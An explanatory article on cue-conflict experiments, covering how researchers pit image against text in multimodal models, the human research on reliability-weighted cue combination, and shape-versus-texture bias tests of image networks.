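# Cue-conflict experiments: finding which input channel controls a multimodal model's decisions

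## What a cue-conflict experiment is and what it can ask of a model

In a cue-conflict experiment, a researcher gives a model two pieces of evidence that support different answers and records which one the output follows. Psychologists developed the method to study how people combine sight, touch and hearing. Researchers now use it on AI systems that take in more than one kind of input.

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a red traffic light, the sentence "the light is green", and the question "What colour is the light?" The answer "red" matches the photograph, and "green" matches the sentence. If the sentence had been "the light is red", the model would probably have answered "red", and the experimenter would have learned almost nothing about where the answer came from. A model would give that answer if it used only the photograph, only the sentence, or both, or if it answered "red"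 to every question about traffic lights.

Published experiments use similar cases. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) pairs an image of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) pairs coloured shapes on a white canvas with text that contradicts their colour. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) gives the example of an image showing a clear blue sky and a passage describing an overcast, grey one.

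### Channels, cues and the models that receive them

A channel is a route by which information reaches a model, such as an image, a text passage, a sound track or the code of a web page. A cue is a piece of evidence about the answer, carried by a channel or a feature within one. A cue conflict is an input built so that two cues support different answers.

The two cues can share a channel. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) includes a picture of a green sign bearing the word "STOP", in which the word competes with the colour. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, gave 0.83 to a description of the colour and 0.17 to a description of the word. The traffic light has a similar complication because the lit lamp has a position as well as a colour. Red is usually at the top, so an experimenter who recolours the top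 lamp green creates a second conflict within the photograph. Perception researchers have long used the term "cue" loosely. In *Merging the senses into a robust percept*, Ernst and Bülthoff acknowledge that it has no precise definition and use it to mean any sensory information that gives rise to an estimate.

Most of the experiments concern vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Their channels are the image and whatever passage accompanies the question. Barua and colleagues tested four such models, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. Judging by their names, three of them have 3 or 4 billion parameters.

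A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The instruction gives a command rather than describing the scene, so it can't contradict the scene the way a caption can contradict a photograph. The conflict arises when the instruction names one task but the layout of the objects suggests another, which it was paired with in training. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, created this conflict by keeping a simulated scene fixed and replacing its instruction with one for a different task that was also possible in that scene.

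Computer-using agents operate browsers, phones and desktop programs. Many receive the same screen as both a screenshot and text. The text is either the document object model, which is the browser's tree of page elements, or an accessibility tree, a similar description that the platform supplies. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show a screenshot in which a highlighted control reads "Reservations". They kept the screenshot the same but changed the matching entry in the page structure to "Budget Truck".

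### Why agreeing inputs hide the source

Write the model's output as

y = g(A, B)

where A is the value that one channel supports, B is the value that the other supports, and g is whatever the model does with them. When the channels agree, the experimenter only ever observes g(red, red) and g(green, green). A rule that copies A fits those observations perfectly, and so does a rule that copies B. The two rules part company only at g(red, green) and g(green, red), and those inputs have to be made, or found in the rare places where the world supplies them.

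Deleting a channel often fails to show whether it matters, because the other channel can supply the same answer. If a model receives a photograph of a red light and the sentence "the light is red", it still answers "red" when either one is removed. A careless reader of those two results would conclude that neither channel matters. Philosophers call it overdetermination when each of two causes is enough by itself to produce an effect. Hitchcock (2007) reports that many of them treat such cases as counterexamples to the idea that an effect would not have occurred without its cause. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) warns that interpretability research inherits the problem, since a researcher who alters one component of a network and watches for a change in the output will systematically miss causes that have a duplicate. The same reasoning applies to a network's inputs.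 A cue-conflict experiment avoids the problem by making the two channels indicate different answers.

### The full design

A single conflict trial proves little. In the opening case, the model might answer "green" because it followed the sentence, because it cannot make out the lamp, or because it favours "green" whenever it is unsure. Experimenters therefore run other conditions alongside the conflict trial. In the table, ∅ marks an empty channel.

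| Condition | Photograph (A) | Sentence (B) | Output | What the condition helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | red light | "the light is red" | g(red, red) | A question or answer format that the model cannot handle |
| A changed alone | green light | "the light is red" | g(green, red) | A bias toward one colour, since the colours have traded places with the row below |
| B changed alone | red light | "the light is green" | g(red, green) | An artefact of image editing, since the photograph is untouched |
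| A only | red light | none | g(red, ∅) | An unreadable photograph |
| B only | none | "the light is green" | g(∅, green) | An unreadable sentence |
| Neither | lamps covered | none | g(∅, ∅) | A default answer that happens to match one of the cues |

The design comes from research on human perception. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011), in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, describe an experiment in which people judged the size of a raised bar by sight, by touch, or by both. When people used both senses, the seen and felt sizes were either equal or different.

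The A-only and B-only rows are single-channel controls, which present one channel alone to show whether the model can read it. A careful experimenter runs them with both colours. Some studies use these controls as a filter. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) keeps only the items on which a model, with no conflict present, identifies the person or object and recalls the relevant fact. Human studies filter people in the same way. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026) trained 78 observers to use the pitch of a sound as a cue to distance. They left 12 out of the analysis of that cue, ten because they could barely tell the pitches apart and two because they had learned the mapping backwards. After filtering, the result holds only for the items or people that pass.

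A channel can't always be shown alone, either. Ernst and Bülthoff point to a study in which people judged the shape of cylinders from texture and motion. Nobody can show motion without some texture to move, so the "motion only" trial also contains a little of the texture cue. Shape and texture in a photograph present the same problem.

The no-evidence row is needed because a model may have a default action that looks like a response to evidence. *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark of driving decisions, includes a case study of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the visual and language information withheld. In the traffic-light task, the model generally chose to stop and wait. On a test made up only of red lights, this default would look the same as reading the light. Xie and Alanwar found a similar default in a robot policy called OpenVLA-OFT. In a scene that allowed ten tasks, an empty or gibberish instruction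 led the policy to carry out one default task, turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. It still completed the assigned task on 10 to 13% of trials, those in which the assigned task happened to be the default one.

Changing the photograph means painting over part of it, and the painting itself may affect the model's answer more than the new colour does. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues redrew the true value onto the same patch of the screenshot, which almost never changed the answer. This control is weaker than it looks because the page structure still held the true value, so a model could have answered correctly without reading the redrawn patch. Showing the model only the edited screenshot would rule this out.

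The table also leaves out the order of presentation. If the sentence always comes before the photograph, a preference for text looks the same as a preference for whatever comes first. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) addresses this confound by swapping the order of the two sources. Order can have a large effect. On web text, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 followed the page structure in 55% of conflicts, but in only 24% when Zhang and colleagues put the screenshot first.

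What a result means also depends on the question. Hua and colleagues asked about a named channel ("What does the caption say?"), so an answer taken from the other channel is a mistake. Barua and colleagues asked about the world without naming a channel, and treated neither answer as correct. A model could report a channel accurately when asked about it and still rely heavily on the other when the question doesn't name one.

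### Four claims that are easy to run together

Reports of these experiments tend to end with a phrase such as "the model relies on text". That can mean any of the following:

- The model can read the channel.
- The channel can change the output.
- The output follows the channel when the two disagree.
- The channel produces the output on ordinary inputs, where the two agree.

Single-channel controls test reading, which is whether a channel can change the output. They compare the agreement row with a row in which only that channel has changed. Reading is a weaker condition than following. If a contradicting sentence lowers the probability of "red" from 0.99 to 0.80, the model still answers "red", but the sentence has affected the output. Counting answers would miss this effect, which is one reason to record the log-odds of the two answers (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities,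 which is zero when they are equally likely).

How far reading and following can diverge is clear from the 120 web-text items of Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI's gpt-4o, which they queried in June 2026, gave the correct on-screen value 92% of the time from the screenshot alone. When they altered the page structure and left the screenshot intact, its answer matched the screenshot on only 28% of items. When they altered the screenshot instead, the answer moved to the new on-screen value on 35%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, read the screenshot slightly less well, at 86%, but followed it on about 60% of items in one test and 63% in the other. Knowing that a model can read the screen would not have told anyone which of these two patterns to expect. (The same group's Perception-Fusion Gap, which a later section takes up, puts reading and following into a single number.)

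A conflict experiment directly measures which channel a model follows when the channels disagree. The claim that the model relies on the same channel for ordinary inputs needs further argument, which more trials alone cannot supply. One procedure could answer from the sentence whenever there is one, and otherwise from the photograph. Another could answer from the photograph, but check it against the sentence and switch to the sentence if they differ; with no photograph, it would use the sentence. Given the same default for the last row, the two procedures produce the same output in every row of the table. Yet when the photograph and the sentence agree, the first procedure takes "red" from the sentence and the second takes it from the photograph. Which channel produced an answer that both support depends on how the model computes g, and the table records only what g returns.

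Zhang and colleagues write that a change of answer after a change in the page structure is "interventional evidence" that the structure drives the model's belief about the screen. That seems right for the altered page. Extending it to the unaltered page assumes that the model doesn't change its procedure when the cues disagree. For human observers, Landy and colleagues raise the possibility that artificial conflicts, larger than any in natural conditions, lead to a different way of combining cues. They suggest checking whether results stay similar across conflict sizes. The same check can be applied to the imagined model that switches to the sentence when it detects a mismatch. If the sentence keeps its influence as the mismatch shrinks toward nothing, that procedure becomes less plausible.

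### Large conflicts and small ones

The traffic-light test has no answer between red and green, so it can show only which cue wins. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test, in which models had to name the animal in a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" across it. Six of seven models answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, in English and in Chinese. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "Cat" 12 times out of 50 in English and never in Chinese. The paper acknowledges that a line drawing offers fairly little visual evidence and that a more realistic picture might have shifted some models. A one-sided result with such a weak image cue does not show how strongly the word influences the models in general. Barua and colleagues make the same criticism of any preference rate taken from one fixed pair of inputs. They instead blur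 the image and scramble the passage by degrees, and record where the preference reverses.

When the answer is a quantity, a small conflict can reveal a weight. Xie and Alanwar asked six vision-language models for the position of a marker on a ruled line, which an image and a sentence both indicated, and on conflict trials they set the two apart by 0.05 or 0.10. Say the image puts the marker at 0.40, the sentence puts it at 0.50, and the model answers 0.47. If the answer is a weighted average,

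y = w·A + (1 − w)·B

then w, the weight on the image, is (0.47 − 0.50) / (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.3. This cue weight says how far the answer moves when one cue moves and the other stays put.

The conflict has to be small because averaging the cues stops making sense when they disagree widely. Landy and colleagues imagine a surface that looks flat-on by one cue and tilted by 60 degrees by another. The average, 30 degrees, is far from both, so a sensible observer would ignore one cue. People behave roughly this way. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, found that a flash pulls the apparent position of a sound less as the two move apart, and the review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* describes the change from merging to separating as gradual. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*,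 cites a working rule for human studies that the cues should differ by 1 to 1.5 times the smallest difference an observer can reliably notice, and never by more than twice that difference.

Even with a well-chosen small conflict, the average answer can't distinguish a model that blends the cues from one that switches between them. A model that answers 0.50 on 70% of trials and 0.40 on the rest averages 0.47 without blending the cues on any trial. Ernst and Bülthoff noted that people who switch between cues can mimic people who weight them. Xie and Alanwar found something close to this in their models, where between 39 and 78% of answers exactly copied the midpoint of the range stated in the sentence. For those models, a weight of 0.3 on the image often meant copying the text on most trials and reading the picture on the others.

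## How cue weights are measured in human perception

For a long time, researchers expected one sense to dominate when two conflicted. In 1964 Irvin Rock and Jack Victor had people grasp a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look like a rectangle. The participants judged its shape almost entirely by sight, an effect psychologists call visual capture. Later experiments found visual capture for size, depth and location too. Vision can also change what people hear. In the McGurk effect, which Harry McGurk and John MacDonald reported in 1976, the syllable "ba" plays over a film of a mouth forming "ga", and many listeners hear "da".

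In the McGurk effect, people hear "da" when it was neither in the sound nor on the lips, so the effect is a poor example of one sense winning. Vision also fails to dominate judgments of surface roughness, where touch counts about as much as sight. A ranking of the senses would need a different order for each property, and it still wouldn't account for the effect of poor light. In the account that largely replaced such rankings, each sense's influence depends on how precisely it can estimate the property being judged.

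### The rule for two noisy cues

Suppose that two cues give estimates x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity. Each is correct on average, and their errors are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), with standard deviations s₁ and s₂. An observer with no prior expectation about the quantity takes a weighted average:

x = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

Because the errors are independent, the variance of this average is

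s² = w²·s₁² + (1 − w)²·s₂²

The best weight is the one that makes s² smallest. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives 2w·s₁² = 2(1 − w)·s₂², and so

w = s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²)

Putting that weight back into the variance gives

s² = s₁²·s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²)

The variance of the combined estimate, s², is always less than both s₁² and s₂². Equivalently, 1/s² = 1/s₁² + 1/s₂², so the reliabilities of the two cues add up. With Gaussian errors, the weighted average is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the two readings most probable. Most human studies use it as the ideal observer.

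In the earlier example of the marker on a ruled line, if the image gives its position with an error of 0.02 and the text with an error of 0.04, the weight on the image is 0.0016 / (0.0004 + 0.0016) = 0.8. The text has twice the error, so its weight is 0.2, a quarter of the image's. If the marker is at 0.50 in the image and 0.60 in the text, the predicted answer is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52. The combined error is √0.00032, or about 0.018.

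The improvement from 0.020 to 0.018 is small. The error would fall most, by a factor of √2, if the two cues were equally good. Ernst (2006) points out that having two cues also helps when one is missing or degraded, because the other can replace it.

### Reading a weight from a small disagreement

To test the rule, an experimenter measures s₁ and s₂ on trials with one cue at a time and calculates the weights that an ideal observer would use. The experimenter then presents both cues together, makes them disagree slightly, and measures how far the judgement moves. The prediction comes entirely from the single-cue trials, so the experimenter fits no parameters to the conflict data.

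Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, call this perturbation analysis, after an engineering technique. In their version, one cue in a scene indicates a depth d and the other indicates d + Δ. The experimenter prepares another scene in which both cues agree and adjusts its depth until the observer can't tell which scene is deeper. If the match comes at a depth d′, the weight on the shifted cue is

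weight = (d′ − d) / Δ

In the ruled-line example, moving the text by 0.10 moved the answer by 0.02, which gives the text a weight of 0.2. Observers match one scene to another instead of reporting depth in centimetres or on a rating scale, because people may use numbers unevenly, which could make an average look like something else. A weight outside the range 0 to 1 would show that the observer is not averaging.

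In an early trial of the method, Landy, Maloney and Young (*Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, 1990) simulated a spotted cylinder rocking back and forth, and varied separately the depth indicated by its texture and by its motion. Texture had a weight of 0.62. When they made the spots more irregular, so that texture was a worse guide to shape, the weight fell to 0.41 and then to 0.18. These numbers come from a single observer, who was one of the authors, so they are better evidence that the method works than of how people in general see.

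The 2002 raised-bar experiment mentioned in the previous section was a fuller test. Four observers, who did not know its purpose, judged the height of a simulated bar about 55 mm tall. They saw the bar as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it between finger and thumb through force-feedback devices. The experimenters scattered the dots in depth to make vision less reliable. Using touch alone, observers could distinguish heights that differed by about 8.5% of the average height. Using sight alone, they could distinguish differences of 4% with no scatter and 20% with the most scatter.

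From those thresholds, the reliability rule predicts a visual weight of about 0.82 for the clean display and 0.15 for the noisiest. On the conflict trials, the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. The measured weights fell as the scatter grew and stayed close to the predictions, so the same people showed something like visual capture with the clean display and something like touch capture with the noisiest. The scatter changed at random from trial to trial, so they must have set the weights during the one second they saw and felt the bar. When questioned afterwards, none of them reported noticing a conflict.

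The same rule explains much of ventriloquism, in which a voice seems to come from the puppet's mouth. In *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, Alais and Burr (2004) asked people to locate brief blobs of light and clicks. People's error was around 6 degrees for the clicks, and for the blobs it ranged from about 1 degree for the smallest to about 20 for the most blurred. On conflict trials, the experimenters moved the blob and the click in opposite directions, by up to 5 degrees each, and asked observers to imagine a single event, such as a ball hitting the screen.

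With small blobs, the event seemed to be where the light was. With blobs 64 degrees wide, it seemed to be where the click was, and with blobs 32 degrees wide, it seemed to be near the average of the two positions. The predictions again came only from the single-cue trials. Reversing the usual result required extreme blur partly because the clicks were hard to locate, as their position depended on only one cue, the difference in arrival time between the ears. Alais and Burr estimate that a blur of about 10 degrees would be enough with natural hearing.

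### Why the disagreement has to stay small

All of this assumes that the observer treats the two signals as coming from one source. People don't always do this, and often they shouldn't. Shams and Beierholm (2011) give the example of loudspeakers playing a news programme while the screen shows a children's programme, two signals that nobody averages. Beierholm, Shams and colleagues (2007) describe the general problem as working out which signals share a source and estimating what that source is like.

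The ideal-observer model of Körding and colleagues calculates the probability that two cues have a common source, and this probability affects how far it merges them. In one version, called model averaging, the final estimate combines the reliability-weighted average of both cues, which is right if there is a single source, with the estimate from the relevant cue alone, which is right if there are two.

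The ruled line shows what this does to a measured weight. Assume that the observer begins by thinking one source and two sources equally likely, and that separate sources could each be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the cues have a common source, the gap between them comes only from noise, with variance v = s₁² + s₂² = 0.002. The probability of a common source is then L / (1 + L), where

L = exp(−gap² / 2v) / √(2πv)

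The table gives the result for an observer who uses model averaging, with the image's error still 0.02 and the text's 0.04.

| Gap between image and text | Probability of one source | Apparent image weight, asked about the image | Apparent image weight, asked about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | below 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

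At a gap of 0.02, both questions give a weight fairly close to the 0.8 that the reliability rule predicts. At 0.10, the gap in the original example, the same observer appears to favour the image heavily or to favour the text, depending on which one the question is about. A weight measured with a large conflict can therefore reflect the question and the observer's suspicion of a mismatch more than how the cues combine when they agree. The exact figures depend on the starting assumptions, and an observer who was more confident that the cues had a common source would keep merging them across wider gaps.

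A similar warning predates causal inference as the usual explanation. In 1995, Landy and colleagues argued from robust statistics, a family of methods that limit the effect of outlying measurements. They proposed that a cue's influence at first grows in proportion to its disagreement with the other cues, then levels off and declines as the cue begins to look like an error. Their 1990 cylinder experiment had hinted at this. When texture indicated much more depth than motion, further increases in texture depth seemed to have less effect. But with only two cues, it is hard to say why the observer would have treated texture, rather than motion, as the outlier.

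### Why the right weights are not enough

A weight that matches the prediction doesn't rule out the switching described in the previous section. An observer who reports the image's value on 80% of trials and the text's on the other 20% also averages 0.52.

The spread of the answers distinguishes an observer who switches between cues from one who averages them. When the cues agree, the variance of the switcher's answers is 0.8 × 0.0004 + 0.2 × 0.0016, which gives an error of about 0.025. That is worse than the 0.020 from always using the image, while averaging gives 0.018. Neither switching nor always using one cue can beat the better single cue, so the important evidence for averaging is an improvement over that cue. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, makes the same argument about sensitivity, meaning how well an observer can distinguish one stimulus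 from another. Higher sensitivity with both cues than with the better one rules out any model that relies on a single cue.

This test can use trials on which the cues agree. That makes it much more useful for studying ordinary inputs than a weight, which can only be measured when the cues disagree. However, Jones compares fourteen ways of reaching a decision from two cues and finds that quite different ones often predict nearly the same sensitivity. A gain in precision therefore shows that both cues contributed, but it often can't show which rule combined them.

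The comparison can also mislead if it uses group averages. Suppose half the people in a group have an error of 1 by sight and 2 by touch, the other half have the reverse, and everyone uses only their better sense when both are available. Everyone's error with both senses is then 1, but the group's average error is 1.5 by sight alone and 1.5 by touch alone. The averages wrongly suggest that combining the senses reduced the error by a third.

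The remedy is to compare each person's two-cue error with that person's own better cue. Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, looked at 45 studies published between 2002 and 2022 and found that 80% had used the group comparison. In their simulations of observers who did not combine cues, the group comparison could produce a false finding of combination in up to 100% of cases. This doesn't mean that 80% of the findings are false, because the size of the error depends on how many people have each cue as their better one. If everyone has the same better cue, the two comparisons give the same result.

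Scheller and Nardini also warn against treating a good fit to the ideal prediction as proof that an observer combines the cues. If one cue has three times the error of the other, ideal combination improves on the better cue by only about 5%, a gain few experiments can detect. An observer who ignored the worse cue would fit the prediction almost as well. The possible gain is largest when the two cues are equally reliable, so experimenters do best to match their reliability.

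The results of the ventriloquism study met this test moderately well. For the blob size closest in precision to the click, all six observers did better with both cues than with either alone, and the group's gain over its better single cues was statistically significant. The paper's main figure, a gain of 1.425 against a predicted 1.414, is relative to the average of the two single-cue errors, which is easier to beat than the error of the better single cue. The evidence for individual observers was weak. The paper's text reports a significant gain for two of the six, but only one of the probabilities listed beside its graph is below the usual 5% threshold.

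### Where people depart from the ideal

Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, repeated the ventriloquism experiment in a preregistered study of 36 people. They adjusted the blur for each person until light and sound were about equally easy to locate, and set the conflict to the smallest difference in position that the person could reliably hear. Precision improved by about as much as the reliability rule predicts, and the improvement was individually significant for 24 of the 36 people. But people gave vision more weight than the rule predicts from its reliability, and this excess was individually significant for 20 of them.

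FORRT's *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as "failed", although the observers did combine light and sound with nearly the full gain in precision. They used slightly wrong weights, but a modest error in the weights barely reduces precision. In the ruled-line example, raising the image's weight from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the combined error only from 0.0179 to 0.0184. An experiment would therefore detect the change in weight much more easily than the loss of precision.

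Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin had already found this bias towards vision in 2003. People in their experiment weighted sight and sound according to their reliability but still gave sight too much weight. They suggested that people overestimate how reliable vision is because they have spent their lives locating things better by eye. Alais and Burr, whose observers showed no such bias, noted that the earlier experiment always shifted sight and sound in the same directions, which gives the senses a chance to recalibrate. Alais and Burr had also trained their observers extensively on locating sounds, which may have taught the observers to rely more on hearing.

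Meijer and colleagues think doubt about a common source is the more likely explanation. Thirteen of their 36 participants said the light and the sound had sometimes seemed to come from different places. Seven volunteered that they reported the position of the light when that happened, which would shift the measured weight towards vision, as in the table above. However, the bias also appeared among the 23 who had noticed no mismatch. This doesn't rule out doubt about a common source, because causal inference doesn't require people to be aware of a mismatch, but the inflated estimate of vision remains a possible explanation.

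People also depart from ideal cue weights when they are confident in an unhelpful cue. In *Automatic multisensory integration follows subjective confidence rather than objective performance* (2025), Gao, Xue and colleagues had 99 people judge whether a sound was moving left or right while dots drifted across a screen. Participants were told to ignore the dots, so the ideal weight on vision was zero. In "high-energy" displays, half of the dots moved one way and a large share moved the opposite way. In "low-energy" displays, a quarter moved one way and few or none moved the opposite way. When people judged the dots alone, they were less accurate but more confident on the high-energy displays than on the low-energy ones.

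The dots still influenced judgements of the sound. The measured weight was 0.29 for high-energy dots and 0.20 for low-energy dots, so the weights followed confidence rather than accuracy. In the model that fitted best, the observer applies a single fixed weight to both kinds of dots. High-energy dots produce more extreme internal signals, which lead to both higher confidence and a larger effect on the judgement. The result therefore does not show that people set the weight by consulting their confidence. Gao and colleagues also tested a simplified causal-inference rule, in which the observer ignores the visual signal once it differs too much from the sound. Their data could not distinguish this rule from the fixed weight.

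### Teaching people a new cue

Experimenters can't control the lifetime of experience people have with sight, touch and hearing. Cue recruitment avoids this problem by teaching people to use a signal that previously meant nothing to them. During training, the experimenter pairs this arbitrary signal with a property that people can already perceive. The experimenter then weakens or removes the familiar cues, or puts them in slight conflict with the new one, and tests whether the new signal changes people's judgements of that property.

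A well-known example uses a wire-frame cube that can appear to rotate in either direction. In training, depth cues make the direction clear, and the cube turns one way when it is high on the screen and the other way when it is low. When the depth cues are later removed, people tend to see the cube turn in the direction that was paired with its position in training. Position now influences what they see, although it has no natural connection with rotation.

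The tests for familiar cues also work for learned ones. In the study mentioned earlier, which trained people to judge distance from the pitch of a sound, experimenters can make pitch and an established cue indicate slightly different distances to measure a weight, or make them agree to test for a gain in precision. A gain is stronger evidence that people combine the cues, because someone who has memorised that high notes mean "far" could shift their answer without combining the two cues on any trial. Single-cue trials are still essential. If someone had learned the pitches backwards but did average the cues, raising the distance that the pitch was meant to indicate would lower their answer, and the formula would return a negative weight. Without single-cue trials, that result would look like evidence against averaging.

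## Shape against texture in image models

The best-known cue-conflict test of neural networks uses pictures that combine the shape of one kind of object, such as a cat, with the surface texture of another, such as an elephant. Like the traffic-light test, it counts how often the answer matches each cue, because no answer lies halfway between "cat" and "elephant".

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, designed the test to settle a disagreement about how convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects. CNNs scan an image with small learned filters, and were then the standard tool for object recognition. Many researchers thought that they combined edges into parts, and parts into whole shapes. Other evidence suggested that they relied mostly on small patches of surface texture. CNNs could still classify pictures with a scrambled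 overall shape, but they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and lose the texture. The sketch results were inconclusive because the networks had learned from photographs and might fail on drawings just because drawings were unfamiliar. The team therefore wanted more natural-looking images that contained both cues.

### How to give a cat elephant skin

The cue-conflict images come from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. The technique uses a trained network's internal responses, which record where edges and parts are in an image. The correlations between these responses, taken over the whole image, record which patterns occur together, regardless of position. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new image until its local responses match those of a cat photograph and its correlations match those of a close-up of elephant skin. The result is a cat with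 wrinkled grey skin against a wrinkled grey background.

The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock. The textures came from 48 images, three per category. An animal's texture was its skin or fur, and a manufactured object's texture was often many copies of the same object, such as rows of bottles. From 7,680 possible combinations, the researchers made 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The two categories matched in 80 of these, which left 1,200 images with conflicting cues. As a single-channel control, the researchers used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

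Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the researchers grouped their outputs into the same 16 classes. The score is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

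where n_shape counts the answers that match the shape and n_texture those that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

To find out whether this came from the networks' design or their training, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category but shape still did. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate than one trained on ordinary ImageNet under most kinds of image distortion, though not under blur.

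A second experiment suggests why ordinary training leads networks to rely on texture. The group tested a modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of an object. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correct category was among its top five predictions 70% of the time. When the network was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, that figure was 10%. A network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes, so ordinary training does little to make it learn them.

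### Training moves the score

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) showed in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that ordinary training choices can easily change the texture bias of CNNs. They first trained networks directly on conflict images, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture when the images were large letters made of small letters, which make both cues equally recoverable.

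They then looked at data augmentation, which randomly alters training pictures to add variety. A standard method crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of the original. A small crop of a dog contains fur but rarely the dog's outline. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other changes added to the effect, as the table shows. Each row includes the changes in those above it.

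| Training of ResNet-50 | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger alterations, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The network's design mattered less. When Hermann and colleagues replaced convolution with attention, which lets each part of the image draw on others according to their content, the shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching CNN. The same architecture can also score differently across studies. Hermann and colleagues' AlexNet, trained with random crops, scored 28.2% on the same kind of images that had given 42.9% in the original study.

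They also found that networks with a low shape bias, which answer by texture, still contain information about shape. They froze trained networks and fitted simple classifiers to their internal responses to the conflict images. A classifier using AlexNet's last convolutional layer recovered the shape category 77.9% of the time and the texture category 65.6% of the time. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Guessing would give 6.25%.

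Later training methods have raised shape bias close to the human level. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) began training with blurred, low-contrast, almost colourless pictures and gradually sharpened them, following measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25. This raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.70 and its accuracy from 63% to 65%. A harsher schedule raised shape bias to 0.90 but lowered accuracy. In a smaller version of the experiment, simulating only the development of contrast sensitivity gave a shape bias of 0.73, while simulating only blur gave 0.41.

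Other training signals can have similar effects. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) found that language guidance during training moved image networks from texture towards shape on a new set of conflict images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the images themselves as well as or instead of their labels, lean more towards shape than traditional CNNs do. It also found that the balance varied widely between kinds of object, which a single average hides.

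A network can have a high shape bias without having learned to recognise whole shapes. Lu and colleagues tested this with scenes whose elements are arranged to form the outline of an unrelated object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 9% of the pictures. One trained on style-transferred images, which does well on the original benchmark, named it in 14%, and the network trained on the developmental schedule named it in 36%. Training on style-transferred images seems to have taught the network to ignore texture without teaching it much about how scattered parts form a whole.

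### The background counts as texture

The design of the images matters as well as the training. Style transfer spreads elephant skin over the whole picture, whereas real elephant skin stops at the edge of the elephant. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, compared this design with the way psychologists test children. An experimenter shows a child a new object, calls it a "dax", and asks which of two other objects is also a dax, when one has the same shape as the first and the other has the same texture. From about the age of two, children tend to choose the object with the same shape.

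The researchers tested networks with sets of three images, in which one image matched the first in shape and the other matched it in texture. They recorded which match produced an internal response closer to the network's response to the first image. This method needs no category names and produces no answers to discard. They then faded the background texture to white in six steps.

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match in only 2% of trials with the full background, but chose shape slightly more often than texture with a white background. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them by attention, chose shape 70 to 80% of the time. Every model chose shape more often as the background faded. Supervised models showed a very similar pattern when the researchers used the original classification method, so the new procedure alone does not explain the change.

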